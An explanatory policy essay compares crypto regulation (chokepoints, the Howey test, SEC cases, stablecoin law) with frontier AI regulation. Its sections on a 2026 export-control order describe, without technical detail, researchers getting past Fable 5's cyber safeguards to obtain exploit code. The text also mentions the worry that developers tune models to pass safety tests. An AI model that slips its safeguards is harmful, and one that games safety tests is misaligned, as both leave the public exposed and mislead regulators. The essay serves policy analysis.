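# Lessons from crypto enforcement for regulating frontier AI developers

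## What did states do about crypto, and why compare it with AI?

Crypto is the industry that issues, trades and stores tokens, which are units that people can own and transfer on a blockchain. A blockchain is a list of transactions copied across many computers, with entries linked by cryptography so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Bitcoin, the first token to catch on, appeared in 2009 as a way to send money without a bank. For some years governments mostly left the field alone. Between 2017 and 2024 they took back much of their control through securities law, bank supervision, licensing, disclosure rules and prosecutions. From 2025 the United States undid much of what it had done.

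Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pose some of the same problems for governments as crypto companies do, because they sell software across borders and it changes faster than legislatures pass laws. Crypto is a useful comparison because officials have already tried a range of tools on a young, rich software industry, and some of the results are known. Few published works compare the two industries directly, so most of the comparison is inferred from evidence about each one.

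Crypto and frontier AI rules differ most in their purpose. Crypto rules mainly protect customers' money and stop illicit finance. For example, a 2025 US law covers stablecoins, which are tokens backed by reserves and meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), issuers must hold at least one dollar of cash, short-dated Treasury bills or similar assets for every dollar of stablecoins, and must run an anti-money-laundering programme. If an issuer goes bankrupt, stablecoin holders have priority over all other creditors. Frontier AI rules mainly address harms to third parties from misuse (such as help with a biological weapon) and from loss of control, meaning a model that acts against the wishes of the people who run it.

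Crypto can also hurt people who have never owned any, as when a ransomware gang takes payment in bitcoin, and some AI laws protect chatbot users. But a customer who cannot withdraw savings from a crypto firm notices at once and knows which firm has the money and how much. Someone who falls ill in an AI-assisted attack has no account with the developer and may never learn which model the attacker used.

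### From a bank account to a private wallet

People who want to buy tokens with money in a bank usually start by transferring it to an exchange, a firm that runs a market in tokens and often keeps them for its customers. The state can intervene at this step through the bank. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and a supervisor can discourage it from serving exchanges at all.

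The exchange credits the $1,000, the buyer places an order, and a token balance appears on the screen. In most cases nothing has happened on the blockchain yet. The exchange has only updated its own books, and it still holds the private key, the secret code that authorises any movement of the token. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, calls this third-party custody. SEC staff warn in *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors* that customers may lose access to their tokens if the custodian is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt. Of all the firms on the route, the exchange is probably the most useful to officials, because it knows who the buyer is, it can freeze the balance and hand over records, and a licensing authority can attach conditions to its licence.

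When the buyer withdraws the token, the exchange signs a transaction that assigns it to an address whose private key only the buyer holds. The computers that maintain the ledger, many of which are called validators, then add the transaction to it. Holding the token this way is called self-custody. The buyer's wallet, a program or a small device, stores the key, while the token exists only as an entry on the ledger. Nobody can issue a replacement key, so a buyer who loses it and has no backup loses the token permanently.

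Financial regulation has trouble here because no firm stands between the buyer and the ledger any more. *Blockchain Compliance* (Charoenwong, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant model of financial oversight as gatekeeper regulation, in which the state gives duties to intermediaries (firms that an activity passes through) and supervises how they carry them out. This saves regulators money, since the firms do most of the checking. But the firms have an incentive to do the minimum, because they bear the cost while the public gets most of the benefit. One such duty is the "travel rule", an international standard under which crypto firms must exchange customer details when they transfer tokens to one another. The paper finds that the rule works reasonably well between exchanges but has problems when one end of the transfer is a private wallet, because no firm is there to receive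 or supply the details. Even then, the exchange has a record of the address it paid out to, and on most blockchains investigators, like anyone else, can follow the token from there.

A stablecoin's issuer keeps some control over the token wherever it goes. Under the U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025), a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it is technically able to obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy them, or to block their transfer. An issuer can take these steps even when the tokens are in a stranger's private wallet, because it controls the program that defines the token. Bitcoin has no issuer to receive such an order.

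The buyer may also use decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain trade, lend or transfer tokens without a firm holding the customer's assets. To swap one token for another, the buyer sends it to a program that holds a pool of both, supplied by other users, and the program sends back the other token at a price set by a formula. To stop such a swap, a state could try to give orders to the people who wrote the program, the validators who process the transaction, the suppliers of the pool or the company behind the website that most people use to reach it. The U.S. Congress put most of them beyond the reach of its stablecoin law, whose definition of a "digital asset service provider" leaves out the programs themselves, the business of developing them, validators, suppliers of pools and the makers of self-custody software. The law's limits on issuing and selling stablecoins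 also do not apply to direct transfers between two individuals, or to transactions through a wallet that lets a person hold their own assets. Other laws still apply to the same people, and a court can always order the buyer to hand over a key.

### The years 2017 to 2026

In 2017 start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling new tokens to the public, often backed by little more than a document describing a plan, and the SEC began to warn that many of these sales fell under securities law. Prices crashed, then reached new highs in 2021. In 2022 several large firms and projects failed, including the stablecoin Terra and the exchange FTX. In 2023 and 2024 US agencies sued or prosecuted several of the largest exchanges, while the European Union adopted a rulebook written for crypto. After the change of administration in January 2025 the SEC dropped many of its cases, and that July the stablecoin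 law passed with the industry's support. A broader bill, the Clarity Act, has not passed. It would have given the United States its first regulatory framework for the whole sector, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance it on 15 September 2026, with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed.

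Other countries took different paths, which differed in who wanted rules as well as in how strict the rules were. In *Into the ether or the state?*, Kellerman and Seddon (2024) traced how the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan came to regulate crypto, and sorted each period by whether the state wanted to write rules and whether the industry wanted to have them. In Japan both soon did. In the EU firms resisted for a while, then came to support rules because they made the firms look legitimate. In the United States, unusually, firms asked for rules and the state held back. It relied instead on regulation by enforcement, which means setting the rules for an industry through lawsuits under existing law. When the SEC told the exchange Coinbase in March 2023 that it was breaking securities law, Coinbase's chief lawyer replied that the company had asked for guidance repeatedly and "mostly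 gotten silence in response". Coinbase was defending itself, and a company may call a rule unclear because it dislikes the answer. But Kellerman and Seddon also judged that the US approach had left the legal status of tokens unsettled. They expected that a state could not ignore an industry's demand for rules forever. The stablecoin law supports this, though the fate of the Clarity Act suggests that the wait can be long.

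### From a chip to a download

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide to where lawmakers could intervene, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use to print them. A government with authority over one of these firms can order it to refuse a customer. The United States has used export controls in this way since late 2022, though it has changed the rules on what China may buy more than once.

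The chips go into data centres. Some developers own theirs, but most rent compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, from a cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Cloud providers bill by use, so they already measure how much each customer consumes. A state could order them to check who their customers are, report very large jobs, or cut a customer off. Curl and Rozenshtein compare cutting off a cloud customer to freezing a bank account because it takes effect at once, whereas a ban on chip sales takes time to disrupt a business. Two US presidents took steps towards identity checks on foreign cloud customers, with orders in 2021 and 2023, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report on their frontier AI work. As of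 March 2026, the identity checks were still unsettled and the reporting rule was still a proposal.

Training is a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. At the training stage, a state would compel the developer. California already does this in a modest way. Under a state law, SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million for failing to report a safety incident or to follow its own published safety framework. Some researchers want to go further and require a licence before any training run above a set amount of compute, an idea that Curl and Rozenshtein class as speculative.

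How much a state can control a model depends on how the developer releases it. If the developer sells access, the weights stay on servers it controls, and customers send requests to the model there. The developer can keep logs, refuse requests, close an account or withdraw the model, and a state can order it to do any of those things. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run the weights. A state can order the developer not to publish them, and can later order a website to take its copy down, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. It can then regulate only the users and the businesses they need to do harm outside the computer. Curl and Rozenshtein describe online marketplaces, gig-work platforms and social networks as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, because a weapon needs ingredients and a propaganda campaign needs an audience.

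Downloading a model resembles withdrawing a token to a private wallet, because in both cases the activity leaves a firm that the state can reach. But a token holder who wants to cover ordinary expenses such as rent will usually have to sell the token through an exchange, where the state has another chance to question them. People who download a model never have to return to the developer, and its weights can be on a million computers at once, while a token is at only one address at a time. Users do need chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

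### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an intermediary or supply that many depend on and few control, so a state can restrict an activity by controlling access to the chokepoint. The idea owes most to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out to explain how a few states came to coerce others through commercial networks that nobody had built for that purpose. As these networks grow, newcomers join the service that most others already use, and operators save money by routing traffic through a centre. Eventually a handful of hubs carry most of the traffic, and a user who dislikes a hub cannot leave it without persuading many others to leave too. Businesses create this structure for efficiency and market power, but it also gives leverage to whichever state has authority over a hub.

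Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use its control over a hub. The "panopticon effect" is the state's ability to gather information that passes through the hub. A state relies on this effect when it orders an exchange to report its customers. The "chokepoint effect" is the state's ability to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub. A state relies on this effect when it orders a bank to stop serving an exchange.

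A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over a hub, and domestic institutions that allow it to act, before it can use the hub to collect data or cut others off. It may therefore have a hub on its territory without having both powers. Farrell and Newman give two examples. In financial messaging, the system through which banks tell one another about transfers, the United States and its allies could jointly demand data and shut out whole countries. On the internet, the United States could get data from the companies at the centre but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

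In an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023), Farrell narrowed the term "weaponized interdependence" to cases in which those who lose access have no very good alternative. His example was dollar clearing, the system that settles payments in US dollars. A bank that loses access to it can no longer operate as a global bank. Australian coal does not qualify, because China could buy coal elsewhere, though at a higher price. Alternatives can also appear later, and pressure on a hub gives people a reason to look for them. For example, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

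The theory concerns states that coerce foreigners, and it excludes ordinary goods with many suppliers. Applying it to a regulator and the companies in its own country stretches it a little, but the mechanism is the same, and the availability of a substitute weakens it in both cases.

### Four conditions

The rest of this reference applies the same four-question test to each lever that states used on crypto. The test draws on the works above, but it is original to this reference and not an established theory.

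1. Is there a party that the state can find and compel?
2. Must the activity keep passing through that party?
3. Can the regulator measure what it cares about?
4. Can anyone repair the harm afterwards?

The four questions do not cover political will. A lever can look good on all four and still go unused because a government does not want to use it, as happened with much of US crypto enforcement after 2025.

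Finding someone to compel looks easier in frontier AI than in crypto. A crypto exchange with an office and a licence is easy to find, but a DeFi program may have no operator at all. There are few frontier developers, and they have large staffs and enormous data centres. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate because there are fewer firms to watch and each can afford to comply. They also caution that where newcomers can enter cheaply, rules that bind only established firms may push the activity towards less scrupulous ones.

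How much users continue to depend on a developer varies with how it releases its model. Customers with paid access need the developer's servers for every answer, so they depend on it more than a crypto exchange's customers ever depended on the exchange. Users who download a copy do not rely on the developer at all. Dependence on chips and cloud services lasts longer, but it may shrink as researchers achieve the same ability with less compute. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of US limits on chips.

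Compliance is easier to measure in crypto than in AI, at least for the things that crypto rules cover. A stablecoin issuer must hold a dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens. Its executives must certify regular reports of both amounts, and accountants examine them. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is. Regulators can count the compute that went into it, but compute is only a proxy for capability, and a poor one if small models become able to do serious damage. Regulators can also require tests, but Curl and Rozenshtein think "safe enough" is extremely difficult to define, and they warn that developers may tune a model to pass the tests without making it safer.

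States need to act earlier when a harm cannot be repaired. A court can order a crypto firm to pay its customers back, and a bankruptcy trustee can share out what is left, so a state that acts late can still do some good. But when a hostile government steals tokens and spends the proceeds on weapons, a later judgment cannot undo the harm. For the worst outcomes that frontier AI rules address, such as mass deaths, it is hard to see what a remedy would be. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability compensates and deters less well when the defendant cannot pay or the harm is too large. Lawsuits after the event, which US crypto enforcement relied on most, are therefore weakest against the most serious AI harms.

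## Could old securities law reach crypto, and can old laws reach AI?

When start-ups began selling tokens to the public, the United States had no law written for crypto, so the SEC relied on two statutes from 1933 and 1934. These laws require anyone who sells a security to the public to register the sale with the SEC and publish details of the business, unless an exemption applies. Firms that run a securities market or broker securities trades must register too. The SEC therefore had power over a token sale or an exchange only if the tokens counted as securities.

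The statutes' long list of securities includes shares, bonds and "investment contracts", a term that Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, together with a contract under which a sister company would tend the trees, sell the fruit and share out the profits. Although the buyers had bought land on paper, the Court held that they had bought an investment contract, because few of them intended to grow oranges or knew how. Under the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if someone (1) invests money (2) in a common enterprise (3) expecting profits (4) from the efforts of others. All four parts must be present, and the name the seller gives the product does not matter.

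### The test applied to one token sale

In July 2017, the SEC published the DAO Report, its first detailed explanation of how this test applied to tokens. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. According to the National Law Review, it sold tokens for Ether, Ethereum's own currency, and planned to spend the roughly $150 million it raised on digital projects. In June 2016, before The DAO had funded any projects, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about a third of the Ether.

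The buyers had invested money. They paid in Ether instead of dollars, but Ether had a market price, and the SEC saw no reason to treat it differently from cash. They were also part of a common enterprise, since the program pooled everyone's Ether and the buyers would gain or lose together. And they expected profits, because the funded projects were supposed to produce earnings for token holders to share, and holders could resell their tokens on several trading websites.

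The Howey test also requires that profits come from the efforts of others, not from investors running the business themselves. This was harder to show for The DAO because token holders could vote on which projects to fund. The SEC concluded that these votes gave holders little control. Slock.it, the German start-up behind The DAO, had picked the "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote, and the holders were scattered and pseudonymous, so they would have struggled to organise against them. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton singles out this finding as a key element of the test in *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses SEC View of Blockchain Tokens as Securities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

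The SEC did not sue anyone over The DAO and published its report as a warning. The SEC (2017) stressed that whether something is a security depends on the facts and "economic realities" of the transaction, whatever technology or terminology the seller uses.

### Three judges, two answers

The DAO was a fairly easy case because it sold its tokens directly to people who knew whom they were paying. Most people, though, buy tokens from strangers on an exchange. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, had to decide whether that made a difference in a case about XRP, a token that the company Ripple had sold in two main ways. Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these sales were investment contracts, since the buyers knew their money went to Ripple and Ripple had told them it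 would work to make XRP more valuable. Ripple had also sold about $758 million of XRP on exchanges, where software matched buyers and sellers anonymously. A buyer there could not tell whether the money went to Ripple, and usually it did not. Torres held that these buyers had not put money into Ripple's efforts in the sense Howey requires, so the exchange sales were not investment contracts. The result was a little odd, because it protected hedge funds under a law that Congress had passed largely for small investors.

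Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected this distinction in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, the company behind the failed stablecoin Terra. Terraform had promoted its tokens to everybody, and Rakoff reasoned that people who bought on an exchange had as much reason to expect profits from the company's work as people who bought from it directly. The two judges disagreed about the law, but they were also ruling at different stages. Rakoff was deciding an early motion, when a judge has to assume that the SEC's version of the facts is true, while Torres had a full record of evidence.

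In March 2024 a third Manhattan judge, Katherine Polk Failla, mostly sided with the SEC in its case against Coinbase. The exchange had argued that an investment contract requires an actual contract that still binds the seller after the sale, and that people who buy tokens on an exchange have no such contract. Failla found it plausible that someone who buys a token is also buying into the project around it, because the token's value, unlike a baseball card's, depends on what its developers do next. She let the SEC pursue its claim that Coinbase was operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, but dismissed the part about its self-custody wallet.

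Trial judges do not bind one another, so only an appeals court could have settled the matter, and none did. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in early 2025, and the appeals in the Ripple case ended that year without a ruling. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* notes that the SEC cited its own discretion, not the merits of the claims, when it dismissed its crypto cases.

### How many cases, and how much money

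The consultancy Cornerstone Research counts the SEC's crypto cases each year. Its *Enforcement during Gensler administration was considerably higher than during the previous administration* (2025) reports 33 cases in 2024, half of them in the two months before the presidential election. That was 30 per cent below the 2023 peak, which must have been about 47. In 2025 the SEC started only 13 cases, five of them before Gary Gensler stepped down as chair in January, according to Chernin's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* reports that this was the lowest number since 2017.

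Penalties reached a record $4.98 billion in 2024 and fell to $142 million in 2025. About $4.5 billion of the 2024 total came from one settlement, with Terraform, which was already bankrupt and could not pay nearly that much. The other 2024 cases accounted for roughly half a billion dollars.

The SEC also stopped suing crypto firms merely for failing to register. All eight actions it brought under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, included fraud allegations, according to *Crypto* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

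### Was this a fair way to make rules?

Gensler argued that the rules already existed. Courts had applied Howey for more than 75 years, to everything from whisky warehouse receipts to payphones, and the SEC had told the industry in its 2017 DAO Report that tokens were no exception. On this view, the firms understood the law and chose not to register because registration would have been expensive or would have ended their business. Coinbase's history gives this some support. Before the DAO Report came out, the company had helped publish a guide to securities law for blockchain tokens, with a legal memorandum from Debevoise & Plimpton, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog post mentions. The SEC also had a respectable reason to avoid precise rules, since promoters who know exactly where the line is can design a scheme that falls just outside it. The Howey Court had wanted a definition flexible enough to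 catch schemes nobody had thought of yet.

The industry replied that understanding the test did not help a firm that had no workable way to register. A registered securities exchange in the United States deals with brokers, while crypto exchanges serve the public directly. A registered exchange can also list only securities whose issuers have registered them (with some exceptions), and hardly any token issuers had. An issuer who tried would have had to fill in forms about directors and classes of shares, which make little sense for a token that gives its holders no claim on a company. Even after registering, the issuer would have had almost no registered venue where the token could trade.

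Registration was difficult but not impossible. In 2019 the start-up Blockstack won SEC clearance for a public token sale under a lighter regime for small offerings. That was a single sale, however, whereas Coinbase was running a market in hundreds of tokens. Coinbase formally asked the SEC to write suitable rules in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, but did not order it to write rules.

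The rulings suggest that each side was right about a different part of the industry. Judges mostly agreed with the SEC that a company selling tokens directly to the public to fund its own project is selling securities, and had already ruled this way against the messaging companies Kik and Telegram in 2020. They disagreed about trading on exchanges, which made up most of the industry's business and where firms had the least chance of registering. The SEC could fairly say that it had warned token issuers, but its claim that the law was clear is much weaker for exchanges, because two judges in the same courthouse interpreted the law in opposite ways within a month.

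### Old laws that reach a frontier developer

No general US statute contains a term like "security" that would cover a dangerous AI model and subject its developer to registration, disclosure and supervision. Frontier developers are instead subject to a collection of laws that apply to them for other reasons. The Federal Trade Commission can sue them for deceiving customers, the SEC can sue them for deceiving investors, and people injured by their products can sue for damages. Most of these laws can be used only after harm has occurred.

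Fewer old laws would let the government stop a model beforehand, and most of them concern national security. One covers military purchasing. In February 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found this an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sanctions law is another possibility, since the Treasury already uses it to ban certain cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is an even weaker basis than export controls, partly because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might well include a model and its answers.

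Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Until June 2026, the bureau's AI controls applied almost entirely to chips.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model, so its safeguards had to hold to keep the public from using those abilities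 in cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two differing accounts of the dispute that followed. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the bypass was serious enough to give people a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

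At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From that moment it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was obeying but disagreed that a narrow bypass justified the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

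Lutnick cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. These may be different reasons. An official who is waiting for the government to patch its own systems is worried about what the model can do at all, whereas the developer can fix a faulty safeguard.

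Negotiation ended the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to let the government test important new models before release, to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside compute for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

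On the public evidence, this particular bypass looks minor. Anthropic tested eight other models and reported that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has published no evidence of its own. It was still reasonable to worry that someone would find a worse bypass, and Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find ones that unlock a wide range of abilities.

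### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented in its breadth, as it covered every foreign national in the world.

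According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on two provisions. One is a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But they know of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person everywhere.

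A more basic problem is that Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers, and its users never saw the weights or the code. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

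The government could have argued that access to a model may give away part of the technology, because rivals can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Companies usually distribute programs as object code, which a computer can run but people can barely read. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to the original source code, but the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Laborious extraction from a model's answers seems no different. Rozenshtein suggested a better argument, that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he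 was writing before the letter was public. The letter targeted the models as a whole, not any particular kind of answer.

No court decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the order deserve some caution.

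### What test governed the order?

A firm that the SEC accuses of selling unregistered securities knows what the SEC has to prove. It can argue to a neutral judge that its buyers did not expect a profit, or that any profit would come only from the buyers' own efforts. Ripple did this and won on about half of its sales by value. The Howey test is vague in borderline cases, but it is public, applies to every seller, and depends on what a transaction does.

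It is hard to find anything comparable in the June order. The regulation's phrase "unacceptable risk" is a loose standard, but Commerce did not explain how it had measured the risk or how much was too much. Within a week, a bipartisan group of four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence lay behind the decision, whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If the events reveal a working test, it is roughly that when officials hear of a bypass that worries them, the model stays off until the developer has fixed it and made promises that satisfy them. Another developer could not use that test to tell in advance whether its own model would pass.

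The lack of a standard also makes it hard to rule out a bad motive. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply-chain label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration have denied any connection, and there may have been none. With a published test, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic's model failed and whether its competitors' models passed.

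Critics of regulation by enforcement in crypto made the same basic complaint, that companies learned the rule only when the government accused them of breaking it. The Anthropic order went further, since the SEC had at least published the DAO Report before it sued most of the industry and had to persuade a judge before it could shut anything down. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

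Export control had one great advantage, speed. Almost seven years passed between the DAO Report and the Coinbase ruling, and people traded tokens throughout, whereas Anthropic's models were offline the same evening as the order. If a model were about to help someone cause mass deaths, seven years of litigation would be useless and a same-day order might be what was needed. The order did well on the first two of the four conditions because Commerce could compel a company and every user depended on that company's servers. A hosted model turned out to be a very effective chokepoint, so the R Street Institute's argument that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints applies better to weights that are already public.

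The order failed on the third condition, a measurable target. Anthropic has since proposed a way to score bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires, and how easily someone could discover it. This is a functional test, like Howey, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same thing. A company drafting the standard for its own product has an interest in where the thresholds are set, so a government would want to set them itself. Whatever standard the US government now uses is not public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not released its framework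 for reviewing models by mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### How far can an agency stretch an old statute?

Two doctrines limit what US agencies can do with old laws. The first is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. Terraform and Coinbase both argued that the doctrine ruled out the SEC's cases against them. Both judges disagreed, largely because they did not think crypto was important enough to the American economy for the doctrine to apply.

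That reasoning would be harder to apply to frontier AI, whose products hundreds of millions of people use and on which much of the economy's investment now depends. A court might still find the June order too small to raise a major question, since it covered two models from one company for 18 days, and judges tend to give the executive more discretion on national security. A permanent scheme requiring approval for every frontier model would be far more vulnerable to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law for such a scheme.

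The other limit comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The change makes little difference to the Howey test, because judges wrote it and have always applied it themselves. It matters more for Commerce, which claims that remote use of a model is an export. That claim is Commerce's own reading of the law and contradicts the advice it had given for years.

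Export control law, the old law that fits AI worst, may also be one of the hardest to challenge. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people challenge agency decisions, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act's provisions on court review. A developer would probably have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had misread a regulation.

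The constitutional argument would probably concern free speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. If the answers are protected, a licensing scheme for models needs the safeguards that Mark and Scher list: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They think a well-designed scheme could meet these requirements. The June order was prompt, ending within three weeks, but it came without clear standards. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter also did not offer notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce decides to reimpose the controls.

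Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments have long built up "regulatory debt" by governing new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. The term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to ship a product on time and then find each new feature harder to add because it has to build on messy code. The June order is one of their examples, along with the pressure that the White House reportedly put on OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation, which left no rule for the next case. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data, instead of adding another makeshift fix.

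Crypto supports their argument only in part. Howey shows that an old law can cover a new technology if Congress wrote it in general terms and the new activity is a version of the old one. A promoter who sells tokens to fund a project is doing much the same thing as one who sells shares in an orange grove. The problems arose in the rest of securities law, where forms and exchange rules assumed companies, shares and brokers, so crypto firms had a duty to register but no practical way to do it. Export law fits AI less well from the start, because its central question is whether something has crossed a border, and Fable 5 would have been no safer in the hands of an American criminal than in those of a foreign one.

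## What did control over bank accounts achieve, and would it work on AI developers?

The SEC had to sue crypto companies one at a time and persuade a judge in each case. Bank supervisors could reach the same companies more quietly through their banks, because almost every crypto business that deals with the public needs one.

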